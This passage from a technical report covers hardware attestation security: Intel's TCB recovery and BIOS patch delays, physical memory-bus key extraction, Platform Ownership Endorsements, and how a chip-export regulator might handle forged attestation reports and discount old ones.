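Intel first writes a microcode update for the processor. Motherboard makers build it into the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, because SGX cannot trust a possibly hostile operating system to install it. The owner installs the new BIOS, and the processor receives new attestation keys tied to the updated version. Finally, Intel changes the status it reports to verifiers, so that machines without the fix no longer count as up to date. A key copied before the fix can then sign only as an outdated machine, and verifiers that require up-to-date machines will reject its signatures.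 This fails if the thief took a deeper secret from which the processor derives its later keys, as in the attack on AMD's Milan processors.

Until the final step of TCB recovery, Intel continues to treat vulnerable machines as trusted. According to *SGX.Fail*, three flaws it discusses became public on 9 August 2022, although its reference list dates Intel's advisories for two of them to June. Intel planned to complete TCB recovery by 7 March 2023, nearly seven months after the August date. After the *SGX.Fail* researchers told Intel what they had done to the Secret Network, it brought the date forward for some machines to 29 November 2022, 112 days after the August date. Some popular servers and desktop machines still had to wait until January 2023. Intel was able to bring the date forward by more than three months, which suggests that the original schedule was partly a matter of choice.

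The flaw behind SGAxe took longer to fix. Van Schaik and colleagues notified Intel of CacheOut, the attack SGAxe builds on, in October 2019. The first results became public on 27 January 2020, and Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June. Someone who read the January publication and could reproduce the attack would have had 134 days before the scheduled fix.

Once Intel has written the fix, board makers still have to deliver it. *SGX.Fail* searched every available BIOS update from six manufacturers for the microcode that fixed six well-known SGX flaws. It found about 5,300 cases in which an update fixed one of the flaws on a particular product for the first time. HP took 25 days after a flaw's disclosure to patch half of its products, while Lenovo took 125 days. The median across the six manufacturers was 52 days.

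The true delays must be longer. The calculation leaves out products that never received a fix, and the researchers could not measure how long owners took to install the updates, which they usually have to do by hand. Data centres have staff to install updates, so their machines may get them sooner than home computers, but restarting a server interrupts service to customers.

| What happened | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed |
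|---|---|---|---|
| CacheOut, the basis of SGAxe | Researchers notify Intel, October 2019 | Scheduled microcode, 9 June 2020 | 7 to 8 months |
| The same flaw | Publication, 27 January 2020 | The same | 134 days |
| Flaws disclosed in August 2022 | Publication, 9 August 2022 | TCB recovery as first planned, 7 March 2023 | 210 days |
| The same flaws, some machines | The same | Revised date, 29 November 2022 | 112 days |
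| The same flaws, some popular servers and desktops | The same | January 2023 | 145 to 175 days |
| BIOS fixes from six manufacturers | Publication of each flaw | Half of a manufacturer's products have a fix | 25 to 125 days |
| TEE.fail bot | Publication, 28 October 2025 | Updated revocation list, 9 November 2025 | 12 days |

A verifier can act before the manufacturer does. *SGX.Fail* advises developers to stop trusting affected machines as soon as a flaw becomes known, because the announcement also alerts attackers. The Secret Network, for example, first revoked its own developer keys, which stopped any new machine from joining. Intel doesn't publish which group numbers belong to machines with one of the flaws, so the network worked with Intel to identify them and then refused those groups.

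A private network can refuse unpatched machines, but an export-control office would not want to lose track of half the machines it monitors because a board maker was slow to release a fix. It could keep receiving reports from unpatched machines, mark those reports as unproven, and send inspectors to those machines first until the fix arrived. Each machine needs to be patched before it gets a new key, because a new key in an unpatched machine is as easy to steal as the old one.

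### Attacks that new keys do not stop

TCB recovery works only if an update can fix the flaw. An update can't fix the flaw behind the physical attacks of 2025, which exploit repetition in the processor's memory encryption. According to Sakurai, only a change to the encryption hardware would fix it. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

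Neither manufacturer has promised a fix. Intel's announcement of 28 October 2025 states that TEE.fail does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to provide mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. The manufacturers are within their rights, since they never claimed to protect against someone with a device on the memory bus. But a verifier can't expect new keys to restore trust in a machine that such a person can reach.

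Intel's update of 9 November therefore dealt with the bot's key but did not stop the extraction method from working. Anyone with the equipment and a suitable server could extract another key and use it until somebody noticed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* concludes that the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

These attacks don't reach an H100's memory, but the same problem would arise if somebody found a cheap way to read keys from an opened GPU package. NVIDIA excludes that kind of attack from its threat model, so it would probably give its customers a similar answer.

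### Endorsing particular machines

If the hardware can't protect a key from people with physical access to the server, the verifier has to know who has that access. An attestation doesn't contain that information, so a quote from a server in a guarded data centre looks the same as one from an identical server in an attacker's workshop.

Intel's remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, or POE, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft for the internet's standards body, defines the format. Every Intel machine of this kind has an identifier, the PIID, which appears in the certificate that comes with its quotes. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs a message that links the PIID to the owner's name and gives a period of validity. The verifier checks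 the quote as usual, compares its PIID with the one in the endorsement, and checks the endorsement's signature against a certificate it obtained separately. It can then apply its own rule, such as trusting only one cloud company's machines.

Checking that a cloud company has endorsed a processor's identifier stops an attacker who steals a key from his own machine and claims to be that company. His forged quotes have to include Intel's certificate for his processor, which contains an identifier the company never endorsed.

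The draft's weak point is that it has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Each one lasts until it expires, which Intel's software sets to five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, with endorsements renewed at each TCB recovery, for example. They also suggest giving each fleet its own signing certificate, since revoking that certificate cancels every endorsement made with it. When a machine changes hands, they recommend a factory reset, which gives it a new PIID that the old endorsements don't match.

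A reset does less against a key that a thief has already copied. The copy still works with the old certificate, and the old endorsement still matches it. Forged quotes will fail if the verifier accepts only endorsements on the owner's current list, or if Intel revokes the old certificate. A verifier that accepts any unexpired endorsement would continue to accept forged quotes, possibly for years.

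Sakurai's design fills that gap with the organisation's own revocation list. It also covers more processors, including AMD's and Arm's, because the organisation issues ordinary certificates for whatever identifier each manufacturer provides. In his tests every operation took less than ten milliseconds, though he had to emulate the Arm hardware because it was not yet available. AMD similarly lets a cloud company's machines sign with a key that AMD issues for that company, but only cloud companies seem able to use this option.

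Adoption of POEs is at an early stage. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel, announced a first version of Intel's tool that could only extract the identifiers, not sign anything. In September 2026, Sakurai described POE as shipping with Intel's standard attestation software. *Physical integrity* compared the providers earlier that year. It was written by an employee of Ritual, who has a stake in the outcome because the company is building a network on this kind of hardware. Amazon and Microsoft already sign for their own machines, using their own formats. Google had no such signature for virtual machines protected by TDX or AMD's equivalent, though it reportedly had work under way. The smaller hosting companies in the comparison had none either, and *Physical integrity* names no provider that was issuing POEs.

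The post also describes Proof of Cloud, in which people check in person that a provider controls a particular processor. Only this level of the scheme is in operation so far, and according to the post, visiting processors one at a time is unlikely to scale. An export-control office would have to do the same work for each processor, but it could check only a sample.

These schemes endorse CPUs. A regulator could sign the same kind of statement for a GPU's device identifier, and the regulator's chip registry already serves part of that purpose.

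### When the owner is the forger

An endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines and makes the organisation responsible for guarding those machines. This suits a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, but it does not help a regulator who suspects the organisation itself, because the organisation would be endorsing its own machines.

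The POE format allows someone other than the owner to sign. An inspector could therefore issue the endorsement after a visit and make it valid for perhaps six months, so that it expires unless somebody returns. Any verifier could then check the endorsement as evidence of the inspection. But nothing would stop the owner from copying a key between visits.

New keys don't help here, because the owner still has the chip, the equipment and the motive. If he extracted one key, he can extract the next. He may not even need to extract it if the manufacturer sends the new key over the network to whoever can prove possession of the old identity, because he can answer in the chip's place and receive the key directly. If he has already shipped the chip abroad, it is no longer in his building to receive a new key.

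The regulator also has to reconsider the owner's other chips, since someone who can extract one key can probably extract more. Suppose the 300 random inspections in a fleet of 10,000 find one chip missing. The best estimate is that about 33 are missing in all, but the number could plausibly be as high as 160. If the missing chip belonged to an owner with 500 others, it makes sense to inspect all 500. Until then, their reports are weak evidence, because the owner has already lied once.

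After that, the regulator needs controls that don't depend on a secret the owner holds. It could require him to keep his chips in a data centre run by someone else or accept frequent unannounced visits, and it could refuse him further export licences. The missing chip's revoked certificate could still help show that the chip is in use. If a customer abroad rents the GPU and checks its attestation, NVIDIA's revocation service will receive a query about that certificate, which could be logged.

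### How far back to discount old reports

A confirmed forgery also casts doubt on reports that the verifier accepted months or years earlier. Those that arrived before the theft are still genuine, because the thief can't go back and add reports to the verifier's archive. Stolen encryption keys do more damage because they also expose data encrypted before the theft, as the Secret Network's master secret did.

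The verifier rarely knows when the key was stolen. The first suspicious report is a poor guide, because the forger may have sent convincing ones for a long time before making a mistake. The safe rule is to discount every report since someone independent last confirmed that the real chip was there and that its record matched. For most chips, that last confirmation will have been at enrolment, because inspections are infrequent. An office that inspects 300 of 10,000 chips a year reaches each chip on average once in 33 years.

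When an outsider forged the reports, the verifier may be able to remove only the forgeries by comparing the archive with the honest owner's log of what her chip sent, if she kept one. If the reports were chained, the verifier would not need her log, since the genuine and forged chains would split at the first forged report.

When a flaw affects a whole generation of chips, the verifier can't tell when keys were stolen, because the flaw existed from the day the machines shipped and someone may have found it before the researchers did. Discarding every report since shipping would be excessive, but reports made after the flaw was published deserve much less weight, because many more people could have stolen a key by then. Inspecting a random sample of chips also helps here. If inspectors find all 300 sampled chips in place, probably fewer than 1 per cent of the fleet is missing, which supports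 the old reports as a group but doesn't prove that any one of them is genuine.

The verifier can re-examine old reports only if it kept them in full, with their signatures. Per-chip certificates make the search easy because each report identifies its chip. With EPID signatures, the verifier can still search if the whole key has leaked, by taking B and K from each archived signature and testing whether K equals B raised to the power of the leaked f. At 0.4 milliseconds each, testing 365,000 reports would take about two and a half minutes. The search finds every archived report signed with that key, including both the thief's reports and those from the original chip.
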